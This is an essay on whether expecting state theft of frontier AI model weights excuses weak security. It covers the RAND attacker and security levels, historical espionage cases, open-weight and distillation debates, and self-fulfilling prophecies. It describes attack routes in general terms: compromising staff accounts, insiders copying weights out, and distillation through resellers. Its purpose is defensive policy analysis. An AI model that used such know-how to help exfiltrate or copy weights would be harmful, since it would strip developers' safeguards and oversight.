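# Fatalism about the theft of AI model weights: does expecting theft excuse weak security and bring the theft about?

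## What would it mean for the theft of model weights to be inevitable?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), security fatalism is the belief that spies will steal the most advanced models whatever developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do, so the developers may as well do less to stop them. Some writers call it "security nihilism" or "security doomerism". People mostly have in mind theft by a state attacker, meaning an intelligence service or a group working for one, with a large budget, plenty of time, spies and legal powers. Critics think that this view excuses weak security and even helps to bring the theft about. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "inevitable" means, and people use the word for at least three different claims.

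### What a thief gets, and what is still missing

The target of the theft is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, uses these numbers in a very long series of calculations that turns one text into another. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model's answers are good, and they are then stored in a file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, puts the size of frontier models (those at or beyond the best of their day) in the terabytes. A single hard drive from a shop can hold a few terabytes.

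The file is worth stealing because making it costs so much more than using it. According to 2024 figures in the RAND report, training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while producing a thousand tokens of text (about 750 words) cost less than half a cent. A thief avoids the cost of training and pays only for the computing power to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies where each number in the file goes, but may be able to work it out from the file itself.

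Theft would probably do more harm by removing safeguards than by losing the developer money. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with weapons, and they can monitor customers and cut them off. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on protecting AI data centres, pointed out in the talk *Security* (2025) that theft removes both protections, because the new owner can strip out the safety training and the developer can no longer control who uses the model or for what. Thiergart considered this a much greater loss than the intellectual property.

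A thief who has the weights still lacks chips, and running a frontier model for the world takes many more of them than running it for a few hundred analysts. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a state like Russia could ever undercut OpenAI on price with OpenAI's own model. The thief also lacks the people who built the model and most of what they know. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that stolen weights give immediate use of one model, whereas stolen know-how helps to build one model after another, provided that the thief has the computers and engineers to apply it. The stolen model also stays the same while the developer goes on to the next version. If models that anyone may download are only a couple of months behind, as Banerjee notes, a stolen one may not be worth much more than they are.

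An important exception is a model that the developer has not released. Banerjee imagines one that makes AI research inside the company five times faster; a lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research in the same way. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect the value of frontier models to shift from serving customers towards in-house research. Being unable to run a public service would then matter less to a thief, although research needs chips too.

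A developer cannot undo the theft of its model weights. Because it still has its own copy, it may not notice the theft for a long time. Unlike a stolen password, which a company can change, stolen weights keep working even after the developer trains a better model, and whoever has them can make more copies. Banerjee mentions training a model to give a hidden response to a secret phrase, so that the developer can recognise it if somebody offers it to the public. This would identify the stolen model but not recover it. By 2024 the RAND report already counted one leading model, arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

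### The RAND scale

How hard it is to keep the weights safe depends on who is trying to steal them. Nearly everyone in this debate uses a scale from Nevo and colleagues, which sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the class of attacker with the same number.

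| Level | Attacker it should withstand | What one operation looks like | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person of limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | A second login check besides the password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy chance (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers and off employees' own devices |
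| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading intelligence services (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state powers behind them | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave |
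| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, skills years ahead of public knowledge | A network with no connection to the outside world |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Some measures rely on the size of the weights file. If a cable is limited to one megabyte per second, for example, two terabytes would take about 23 days to copy out, which gives the defenders time to notice.

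Even a very good defence can have poor odds over a long enough period, because even the highest security levels allow for some attacks to succeed. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart most" standard operations by leading services, and SL5 requires only a plausible claim that a system can do the same against top-priority ones. The leading states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year across all their targets. If fifty of these hit the same developer over the years, and each independently had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. This number is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent (a failed one may alert the defender or teach the attacker something). Security reviews currently put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly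 Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

### Three claims behind one word

Let p(e) be the probability that a state attacker copies the weights of a particular model by a particular date, given that the defenders make an effort e. Effort here includes money, but also slower research and plain inconvenience. Someone who calls theft inevitable could be making any of these claims:

- Impossibility: p(e) is close to 1 for every effort that anybody could make, governments included.
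- Affordability: p(e) is close to 1 for every effort that a single company could afford.
- Present effort: p(e) is close to 1 for the effort that the developer is making now.

The impossibility claim is that no vault, staff or network anyone could build would keep a top intelligence service from getting the weights. A few of the experts whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed came close to saying this. Opinions in the RAND report range from the view that SL3 would hold off every attacker to the view that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, so appealing to the experts will not settle the matter. If the claim is true, money spent on stopping that attacker is wasted, though the developer would still need security against all the others. The developer should also be asking whether to train the model at all and how to limit the harm after a theft.

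The affordability claim is that a company knows roughly what would work but would fall behind its rivals if it paid for it alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues similarly that SL5 takes measures "far beyond what private firms can provide". Each further layer of security costs much more than the one before, while much of the benefit goes to society rather than to the company that pays. Strict security could also limit how companies train models. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would let so little data leave the rooms that hold the weights that training one model across several distant sites might become infeasible. The natural response to the affordability claim is to get others to share the cost. *AI Security Priorities* suggests government co-funding and shared infrastructure, and the American think tank IFP has published a proposal for a national sprint towards SL5.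 It would be odd for a company to believe the affordability claim and not ask for such help.

The present-effort claim is "On our current budget and plans, somebody will have the weights by 2028." The title of the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* makes a similar claim. The response is to change the budget and the plans. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues listed eight urgent measures, including cutting the number of people with access to the weights. They judged that most were feasible within about a year but not yet fully in place at the leading developers. SL5 would take longer to reach. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and say this requires starting now, because nobody can put up the buildings or redesign the chips at short notice.

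If nobody could prevent the theft, then no single company could, and present efforts will fail. But a developer's failure at its present level of effort is hardly any evidence that prevention is impossible. On the security-level scale, a company at SL3 would be expected to lose to an OC5 attacker, so its loss wouldn't show whether SL5 would hold. A claim about what is possible now can also be mistaken for a claim about what will ever be possible. When Nevo and colleagues wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible", they were writing about 2024, and they guessed that the missing measures might take about five years.

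All three claims also require that some state will try hard enough, a premise people tend to leave out. An OC5 operation is one of the few that a leading state gives top priority. The premise looks fairly safe for a model that can automate AI research, but less so for an ordinary commercial model with a free rival a few months behind it.

### When a forecast becomes fatalism

None of these claims amounts to fatalism on its own. Security fatalism is the belief that theft will happen whatever anyone does, used as a reason to do less. The right level of effort depends on how much p(e) falls as e rises, and that fall can be large even when p(e) is high. Suppose that a state has a 90% chance of getting the weights in the next three years, and that doubling the security budget would reduce this to 60%. The extra money would be well spent, even though theft would still be likely. If the chance were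 instead 20% and no amount of spending could change it, extra spending would be wasted despite the lower risk.

Thiergart, for example, is pessimistic but not fatalistic. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart placed most of the leading companies between SL2 and SL3, far below the security needed to stop a determined state, and estimated that work on SL5 was about three years late. Thiergart still concluded that "it's not over yet" and that a hard push could succeed, or at least make the attack much more expensive.

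In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage uses a somewhat wider term than "fatalist". His "security doomers" think either that no one can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research down too much to be worth it. He calls this a reasonable perspective, though he doesn't share it. People who hold the second view should reconsider if protection comes to slow research less or the model becomes more dangerous. Neither change gives fatalists a reason to reconsider, because they think protection would fail anyway.

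Critics argue that fatalism about theft is convenient and self-fulfilling. Strong security is expensive and slows everyone down, so a company under pressure from its rivals has a motive to believe that strong security would be useless anyway. A company that acts on this belief spends too little on security, and its weak defences then make theft as likely as it predicted.

The main reply is that a developer can honestly tell the public that it would probably lose to a top-priority state operation and still work to make that less likely. Those who give this reply add that overstating the defences would be worse, because governments and customers would rely on protection that does not exist.

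## Who thinks theft cannot be prevented, and what do they conclude from it?

Many people who work on AI security expect a determined state to get hold of a frontier model's weights. They have good reason to, because intelligence services have robbed or sabotaged targets that their owners badly wanted to protect, and AI companies are hard to defend. They agree much less about what to do next.

### What states have stolen and sabotaged

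Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, began his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* with the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter jet. The United States had invested more than $50 billion in the jet's intellectual property, and Chinese spies still got many of the designs. Discover reported that intruders copied several terabytes of data on the aircraft's design and electronics. A frontier model is about the same size. Ladish blamed the supply chain. Many companies work on the aircraft, and the attackers broke into some of the weaker ones and moved from there to the others.

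The programme's enormous budget is therefore little evidence of how well each contractor guarded its share of the data. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, told a Senate hearing that he was confident about the protection of the classified material but "not at all confident" about the unclassified, according to Breaking Defense (2013). If he was right, the strictest protection held and the thieves took data that was less well protected. He may have been wrong, because Fortune (2017), citing documents that Edward Snowden released, reported that Chinese hackers had also accessed top-secret F-35 data.

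The theft from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), revealed in 2015, did great damage but is poor evidence that theft is inevitable. Chinese state hackers took about 22 million records and the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. The records included security clearance forms, in which applicants list their debts, romances and foreign contacts, information that could be used for blackmail. Ladish added that China could also identify CIA officers posing as diplomats, because they were missing from files that would list real diplomats.

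eWeek reported that OPM had spent $7 million a year on cybersecurity, or about 32 cents for each person whose data it lost. In 2015 it spent only $2 million on preventing intrusions, while the Department of Agriculture spent $39 million, according to The Intercept's *OPM Spent Less Than Nearly All Other Federal Agencies on Cybersecurity* (2016). The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), based on a year-long investigation, concluded that the breach "was preventable" and that the agency's leaders had ignored repeated warnings from their inspector general. The committee's senior Democrat called the report flawed because it overlooked the contractors' share of the blame. Even so, OPM had neglected basic security, so its breach is little guide to the limits of defence.

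The sabotage of Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, is harder to dismiss. The plant was underground, heavily protected and cut off from the internet, yet American and Israeli services got a sabotage program called Stuxnet into its control systems. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) relays findings by the newspaper de Volkskrant that Dutch intelligence had recruited an engineer, Erik van Sabben, who did business in Iran and had family there through his wife, and that he released the program inside the plant in 2007. The newspaper put the cost of Stuxnet at $1–2 billion. Hackread's *Dutch Intel Agent Deployed Stuxnet via Water Pump to Disable Iran's Nukes* adds that some experts doubt the figure, and that van Sabben may have brought in only an early, less harmful version. Even at half that cost, the operation fits RAND's description of its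 top class of attacker.

Stuxnet did limited damage. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, described the better understood of its two attack routines. The program sped the centrifuges up for 15 minutes, to about the speed at which the rotors fly apart. After 27 days it ordered them almost to a standstill for 50 minutes. It also switched off the warnings to the operators. In late 2009 or early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, over a tenth of the peak number, and Stuxnet is a reasonable explanation. But the plant's output of enriched uranium rose in those months. Albright and colleagues wrote that the attack failed if its aim was to destroy the whole plant quickly.

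Natanz is a warning that disconnecting the network that holds model weights wouldn't keep out an attacker who can recruit someone with a pass. But the saboteurs only had to get a small program in, while a thief has to get terabytes out, so slow cables hinder only the thief. An insider who can copy the weights to a hard drive and carry it out avoids the cables, so defenders have to watch the exits and data ports as closely as the network.

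These are also only the cases that became public. Ladish pointed out that most targets on leaked lists from the US National Security Agency (NSA) never appear in public reports of break-ins, so there must be many more successes than outsiders can count. But failed operations rarely make the news either, so we know that leading states can beat serious defences but not how often they try and fail.

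### What makes AI companies hard to defend

Model weights are useful only while they are loaded on large numbers of chips to serve customers and help researchers, so a company can't keep them locked in a safe for most of the year, as it could a secret formula. Alongside those chips, the company uses everything else Ladish listed: employees' laptops and browsers, chat and shared documents, machines that collect training data, code repositories, and public websites. Nearly all of these depend on software that outsiders wrote and maintain. The company can isolate these systems from one another, but that is difficult, and it has to maintain the isolation while its engineers rebuild the systems for the next model.

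Staff are another weak point, because researchers need to work with the model and hiring laws restrict what employers may ask about candidates' lives. Attackers often start with people because this takes few resources. In 2022 Lapsus$, a group that Ladish described as not far off a bunch of teenagers, took source code from Microsoft and the chip company Nvidia, along with the login details of 71,000 Nvidia employees. It got in by tricking people and used no zero-days, which are software flaws that the makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. AI companies are open to the same methods. Harjas (2026) recounts in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* how the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employee accounts. Getting into staff accounts is not the same as copying the weights, but a state could start in the same way and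 then use zero-days, bribes and years of patient work.

The strongest case for expecting theft is that the defender must protect thousands of people and machines for as long as the model matters, while the attacker only has to get through once. In early 2024, Ladish thought that some state had probably already stolen model weights.

Attacks are expensive too, though. A good zero-day costs millions of dollars to develop, and each use risks exposing it, after which the software's maker fixes the flaw and the attacker has to find another. Ladish thinks advanced states can break into almost any target but have to be selective. Making theft more expensive may therefore deter some attackers even where it can't make theft impossible. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take a third of an AI company's budget, but he still called the problem "one of the most tractable" in AI safety because it requires no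 new fundamental science. He wanted governments and companies to solve it together, since companies have most of the best defenders and governments have the best attackers to test them.

### Preparing for the aftermath instead

Others with the same low opinion of the defences have given up on prevention. In an online exchange in 2024, one participant wanted developers to reach SL5 by the time AI was speeding up AI research tenfold, and took SL5 to mean that a top-priority Chinese operation would have an 80–90% chance of failing over two years. A veteran of formal security work replied that no measures would protect a file in daily use that well, short of never creating it. The veteran thought that RAND's list left out standard spying techniques and that companies would never accept even what was on it. In the veteran's experience, clients used to ask for the highest assurance, refuse it when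 they heard what it would take, then install something much weaker and call it equivalent.

The veteran concluded that developers should focus on limiting the harm after a theft, for example by fixing flaws in widely used software before a thief can use the stolen model to find them. The veteran thought effective security would more or less shut a developer down and leave the frontier to whichever company didn't bother with it. The veteran had little hope for limiting the harm either, because a company that prepares for the aftermath has to admit that its defences will probably fail.

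The advocate of SL5 answered that the veteran had read "top-priority" too broadly. The term meant one of the few most important hacking operations of a year, not an effort on which a state stakes its survival. The veteran accepted the distinction but did not change the verdict. Neither had evidence that could settle the disagreement, because no AI company had ever implemented SL5.

The veteran was making both the impossibility claim (no measures would work) and the affordability claim (a company that adopted them could not go on competing). Preparing for the aftermath makes sense under either claim, and under the present-effort claim too, because nobody should rely entirely on a defence that might fail. Giving up on prevention needs a much stronger argument, because smaller improvements may be possible even when an 80% chance of holding out for two years is not. Holding out for eight months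 instead of two months would be worth a lot if the developer used the time to repair the software that the model could attack. Some of Brundage's "security doomers" reason like the veteran. Their affordability claim could more easily stop being true than their impossibility claim, because governments could pay part of the cost.

### Releasing the models openly

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drew a far more optimistic conclusion from the same premise. In July 2024 Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models, and critics asked whether this helped China. Zuckerberg replied in the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that closing the models would not keep China out and would only put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage. "Stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", he wrote, and most technology companies were far from working in a way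 that would make it harder. (For the largest models a thief would have needed a hard drive instead.)

Zuckerberg's argument is partly right. If a rival state is certain to get the model, secrecy keeps it only from others, such as friendly universities and small companies. But he was describing how companies worked in 2024, which supports only the present-effort claim. His conclusion needs at least the affordability claim, because if poor security is all that makes theft easy, companies could improve their security instead.

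The argument also holds only if theft is about as bad as release, and it usually isn't. A spy service that steals a model has one copy, perhaps months late, and good reason to keep it to itself. A company that publishes the weights gives them on the first day to every government, criminal group and individual with enough computing power, including those who could never have stolen them. Zuckerberg's answer, according to Time, was that governments and institutions with more computing power would be able to check bad actors with less. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, objected that not all large actors are benevolent and that authoritarian states would use models like Llama to hold on to power.

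Zuckerberg's position has since changed. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported. His August 2026 essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, supports open models again, but now on the grounds that spreading AI widely would keep any one company, government or machine from gaining too much power. Meta released an open model small enough for a personal computer alongside the essay, while its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 was to reach developers separately, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. He also calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" in the essay. Anyone who believes that should want strong security, since delaying a thief by two months would protect such a lead.

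In March 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was quarrelling online with Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor who had defended the company's growing secrecy. Andreessen argued that if advanced AI was like the atomic bomb, American labs were the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese" and the government must nationalise OpenAI at once. He didn't want nationalisation. According to Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*, he was ridiculing closed development. Elon Musk agreed that the labs' security was weak, writing that a state could easily steal their intellectual property.

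This works quite well as ridicule, because people who compare their product to the bomb but guard it like an ordinary office do look inconsistent. However, they could resolve the inconsistency either by dropping the comparison or by guarding the product better. Andreessen's firm still favours openness. Its summary of an April 2026 interview with his partner, a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), says that keeping secrets "was always a delusion" because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. The number of employees from one country is hardly evidence that any of them steals, and even less that access controls could not stop those who tried.

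Harjas starts from much the same premise but reaches the opposite policy. If a state could easily steal from the leading companies, a company that builds an automated AI researcher risks handing it to China and losing the lead that was supposed to allow time for caution. Harjas therefore thinks the United States should not let its companies push the frontier until they can withstand attacks by a state. The argument needs only the present-effort claim, and it makes sense only if better security is achievable, since otherwise the wait would never end. It also depends on the remaining competitors being far enough behind that the United States can safely wait.

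### Would better security speed up the race?

Some writers doubt that better security would be good even if it worked. The forum post *Hot Take* argues that each step towards better security makes it a little more attractive to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can). It compares two extremes. At one, anybody could steal any trained model, so nobody would gain much by paying for the training, and AGI would come only from a philanthropist. At the other, theft would be impossible, and companies and states would race to build AGI because the first to succeed could dominate everyone else.

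Suppose, for example, that a state gains W if it wins the race and is worse off by L if it loses, and that the loser has probability q of stealing the winner's model and catching up. The expected difference between winning and losing is then (1 − q)(W + L). If better security cuts q from 90% to 60%, this difference rises from 0.1(W + L) to 0.4(W + L), which makes the incentive to race four times as large.

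This argument works only if security spending lowers q, so nobody who thinks theft is unstoppable can use it. It is consistent with the present-effort claim. A company could not consistently excuse weak security by arguing both that security measures are useless and that they would work so well that they would start a race.

*Hot Take* also notes, against its own argument, that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion even though states could almost certainly steal its models. One likely explanation is that investors expect their returns to come from customers, and a foreign spy agency with a copy of the model doesn't take many customers away. Weak security might then reduce the rivalry between states but do little to slow the companies that build the models. The post also leaves out misuse, and concedes that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse.

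A related argument is that theft could reduce mistrust between rival states. A state that cannot see how far its rival has got may assume the worst and speed up, whereas one that has stolen the rival's model knows where it stands. Counting an enemy's missiles can calm an arms race in the same way. But stealing a model, unlike counting missiles, also gives the thief the technology itself, which it can use to build the next model.

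Defenders of security answer that theft leaves the leading developer less time to be careful. Suppose that the leader could get from its present model to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in eight months at full speed, and that a rival with a fifth of the computing power steals that model. The rival would probably need 40 months, but the leader can't be sure and has to allow for as few as five, so it hurries. Had the theft failed, the rival would have needed at least another year to build an equivalent model, so the leader could have counted on 17 months. It could then have used half its computing power for safety research and still finished in 16, assuming that progress is proportional to computing power. These numbers are invented, and a real company might not use its lead this way. But the example shows that concern about racing can count for or against security, depending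 on whether developers race to gain a lead that is safe from theft or use such a lead to take more care.

A government would probably take over the protection of such a model eventually. If it does so just after a theft, it will have strong security and a rival close behind, which is about the worst combination for anyone hoping to avoid a race.

### Distillation: copying without stealing

A last reason for not bothering with the weights is that rivals can get much of their value without stealing them. In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's answers, which gives it some of that model's abilities. The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory by the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba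 and Moonshot AI, of drawing billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with their government's knowledge. They say the companies used grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them.

According to the agencies, this saved the Chinese companies considerable time and money and formed the core of their strategy. Moonshot, for example, used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its open-weight model Kimi K3. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that K3's release squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. Some details of the advisory look careless. Its list of models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't release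 until that August, though the general picture doesn't depend on that entry.

The argument from distillation does not depend on any of the three claims about inevitability, because distillation has no bearing on whether a state can steal the weights. For a model on public sale, theft may add less to what an attacker can get through distillation than it used to, and a developer could reasonably move some of a fixed security budget towards catching distillers. The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with other providers, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, but they do not suggest guarding the weights any less.

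That would not follow either. A distiller gets only an imitation, and needs a capable model of its own and the computing power to train it, while a thief gets the original and can strip out its safety training. The developer can also cut a distiller off halfway. Most importantly, outsiders cannot distil a model that the developer keeps for its own research, because they never see its answers. The models that would do the most harm in the wrong hands may well be among these, and their weights are still the main thing to steal.

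The distillation campaigns are weak evidence against the most pessimistic view of theft. Over nearly two years, six companies went to great trouble to collect American models' answers one request at a time. They would have had less reason to do this if somebody could have given them the weights. A spy service might be keeping stolen weights to itself, and distillation is cheap enough to be worth doing even for a company that has the weights. But even if American models were as easy to steal as Zuckerberg and Musk supposed in 2024, the Chinese companies that most wanted them don't seem to have benefited.

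## How could a belief in theft bring the theft about?

A prediction can change the future only by changing what people do. Forecasting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit, but a rumor that a bank is about to fail can make it fail if enough depositors withdraw their money. The sociologist Robert Merton used both examples in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the essay that introduced the term.

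In Merton's imaginary example, set in 1932, customers crowd into a sound bank one Wednesday to withdraw their money because of a rumour that it is insolvent. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the longer the queue grows, the more reason customers have to join it. By the end of Thursday the bank is ruined. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a "false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a way that makes it come true. He called the result a "reign of error", because the people who believed the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof that they were right.

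*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) narrows this definition with two tests. A different belief would have led to a different outcome, and at least some of the people involved don't see that their own belief helped to produce it. British drivers who keep left because they expect everyone else to do so pass only the first test, since they know that this shared expectation is what keeps everyone on the left. An AI company's fatalism about theft passes both if the company would have kept its weights had it had more faith in its defences, and if it takes the loss as proof that defence was hopeless.

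There is only weak support for even the standard example, in which a run ruins a sound bank. According to the research that Biggs reviewed, runs forced sound banks to suspend withdrawals temporarily, but there is little evidence that they often destroyed solvent ones. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting for Merton's story, the banks that failed already differed financially from those that survived. Similarly, an AI company that expected theft, spent little on security and lost its weights might have lost them anyway.

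### The Lazy Argument

The step from "it will happen" to "there is no point in trying" is at least two thousand years old. Ancient philosophers called it the Lazy Argument, or the Idle Argument. Cicero describes it in *On Fate* (available in Latin and English at the Logic Museum) using the example of an illness. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to, you won't in either case. One or the other is fated, so calling a doctor is pointless.

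Cicero noticed that the argument doesn't need fate. It is no stronger or weaker if one assumes only that a statement about the future is already true or false. A company could reason that somebody will steal its weights by 2028 or nobody will, so security is either useless or unnecessary, but it could give the same reason for removing the locks from its doors.

Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, believed that everything was fated but rejected the Lazy Argument. He held that fate could settle an outcome together with the action that led to it. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it makes no sense to add "whether or not he has an opponent". In the same way, a patient may be fated to recover by calling a doctor. Hildebrandt (2022) points out in *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* that the two cases differ a little, because nobody can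 wrestle alone but some patients recover without a doctor. Hildebrandt concludes that Chrysippus must have meant all the causes that actually bring an outcome about, including those that are not always necessary.

On this view, even a theft that is certain to happen may be certain partly because neglect lets the thief in. "Somebody will steal the weights" does not imply "somebody will steal the weights whatever we do". A forecaster who puts the chance of theft at 90% is usually estimating p(e) only for the effort e that the company seems likely to make. Anyone who makes the Lazy Argument mistakenly applies this estimate to every possible level of effort.

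Hildebrandt cites an ancient report that Chrysippus also thought nobody should listen to idle or guilty people who take refuge in fate as if in a temple.

### Complaints about "security nihilism"

In 2016, the security engineer Chris Palmer complained about "security nihilism", the belief among many people in technology that defence was impossible and that the money would be better spent on features and speed. Palmer answered that software engineering, though a young discipline, had already found techniques that worked, but that programmers often ignored them. Palmer thought the main obstacles were economic, political and personal.

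In the essay *Security Engineering As Caring-For*, Palmer recalls working as a consultant and seeing executives put off dealing with serious break-ins that would not have been very expensive to fix, while their security engineers despaired. The best-protected company Palmer came across was a small start-up that could afford only two weeks of one reviewer's time. Its engineers had kept the system simple and chosen a programming language that rules out many common flaws. These are one consultant's memories, and the start-up probably never had to face a state attacker. But these examples suggest that weak security often has more to do with priorities than with what is possible.

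The cryptographer Matthew Green made the best-known version of the complaint in 2021. Newspapers had just reported on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, including those of journalists and opposition politicians. The numbers were said to be possible targets of Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Amnesty International had found that Pegasus could take over a fully updated iPhone, in some cases apparently without the owner touching anything. Some security experts shrugged this off, saying that perfect security doesn't exist.

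Green agreed that nobody could stop every attack of this kind, but thought Apple could do much more. Its messaging app opened complicated files from strangers using old code that was prone to dangerous errors. Apple had put a filter in front of this code, which was cheaper than rewriting it. Green wanted Apple to rewrite the code so that each attack would be so expensive and risky that NSO could no longer sell them to any government with the money. But he argued that Apple would pay for this work only if people kept blaming it for infected phones. If they excused Apple because targeted attacks are hard to stop, it would not improve its security.

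Green's economic argument is weaker for model weights. NSO's customers wanted to infect thousands of phones, so any rise in the price per phone protected somebody. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, and a state that wants them badly may be willing to pay ten times as much for it. Green's point about blame carries over better. The problem may even be worse for AI companies, because their customers would probably notice nothing if a spy copied the model they were using, whereas a journalist whose phone has been infected has every reason to complain.

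### A company that never finds out

A simple model shows how a company could hold on to a mistaken belief about its security. Suppose that the chance of a state stealing its weights over two years is 0.9 if the company makes a low effort to protect them and 0.5 if it makes a high effort. The high effort costs an extra $1 billion, and a theft would cost the company $10 billion. The high effort therefore avoids an expected loss of 0.4 × $10 billion = $4 billion and is well worth making. The managers don't know these probabilities, though, and can act only on what they believe. (All the numbers are invented.)

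| Chance of theft, as the managers see it | Effort they choose | True chance of theft | What experience could teach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 at either effort | Low | 0.9 | Nothing, because their forecast looks right |
| 0.9 at low effort, 0.5 at high | High | 0.5 | That high effort works as well as they expected |
| 0.5 at either effort | Low | 0.9 | That the danger is greater than they thought |
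| 0.9 at low effort, 0.2 at high | High | 0.5 | That high effort achieves less than they hoped |

The managers in the first two rows agree that the company is in great danger if it makes little effort, but they do opposite things. Neglect comes from believing that effort makes no difference, not from believing that the risk is high, which may well prompt people to do more. The managers in the third row think the risk is only moderate, but they neglect security because they believe effort won't change it. They may learn that theft is more likely than they supposed, but they never find out what a high effort would have achieved. The optimists in the last row discover their mistake because they make a high effort.

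A single company would learn more slowly than this, since all it can observe in two years is whether a theft happened, and it may miss one that did. But even a theft that everybody notices would not support the view of the fatalists in the first row that effort is useless, because at low effort the chance of theft is 0.9 whether or not effort works. Managers who predicted the theft would have been right about that, but the theft would not show that they were right to make little effort.

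This differs from Merton's bank, where the rumour of insolvency comes true. The managers' belief that a high effort would not help is still false after the theft, but they keep it because nobody tests it.

Doctors have the same difficulty with patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary patient, Hans, whose tests suggest severe brain damage. The doctors and the family agree to withdraw life support, and Hans dies. His death makes the prognosis look right whether or not it was. A mistaken good prognosis is easier to detect, because treatment continues and the patient does not recover.

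Mertens and colleagues call a prophecy "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it only determines how an outcome that would have happened anyway comes about. If a hundred companies like the one in the model all made a low effort, about 90 would lose their weights. If they all made a high effort, about 50 would. Assuming that better security never causes a theft, the belief would therefore cause about 40 of the 90 thefts, and the other 50 would have happened anyway. Nobody could tell afterwards which thefts the belief had caused.

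Doctors sometimes learn by accident what happens when treatment continues despite a bad prognosis. The review *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* mentions patients who survived and recovered well after their doctors delayed withdrawing treatment to allow for organ donation. Doctors can't just set up more such tests, because continuing treatment against a credible bad prognosis may leave someone alive in a terrible condition. AI companies don't have that excuse for not testing a gloomy forecast, because improving their security would probably waste money and time at worst.

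A forecast can get better at predicting even while the policy based on it does harm, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a hospital decides to give radiotherapy only to the dying cancer patients who are likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter expected lives, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. They then die sooner, which widens the gap between the two groups and raises the statistical model's score for telling them apart. The paper analyses a simple setting in which everybody used to get the treatment and the prediction depends on a single yes-or-no characteristic. If the treatment helps both groups, withdrawing it from the one with the worse forecast always harms that group and never lowers the model's score.

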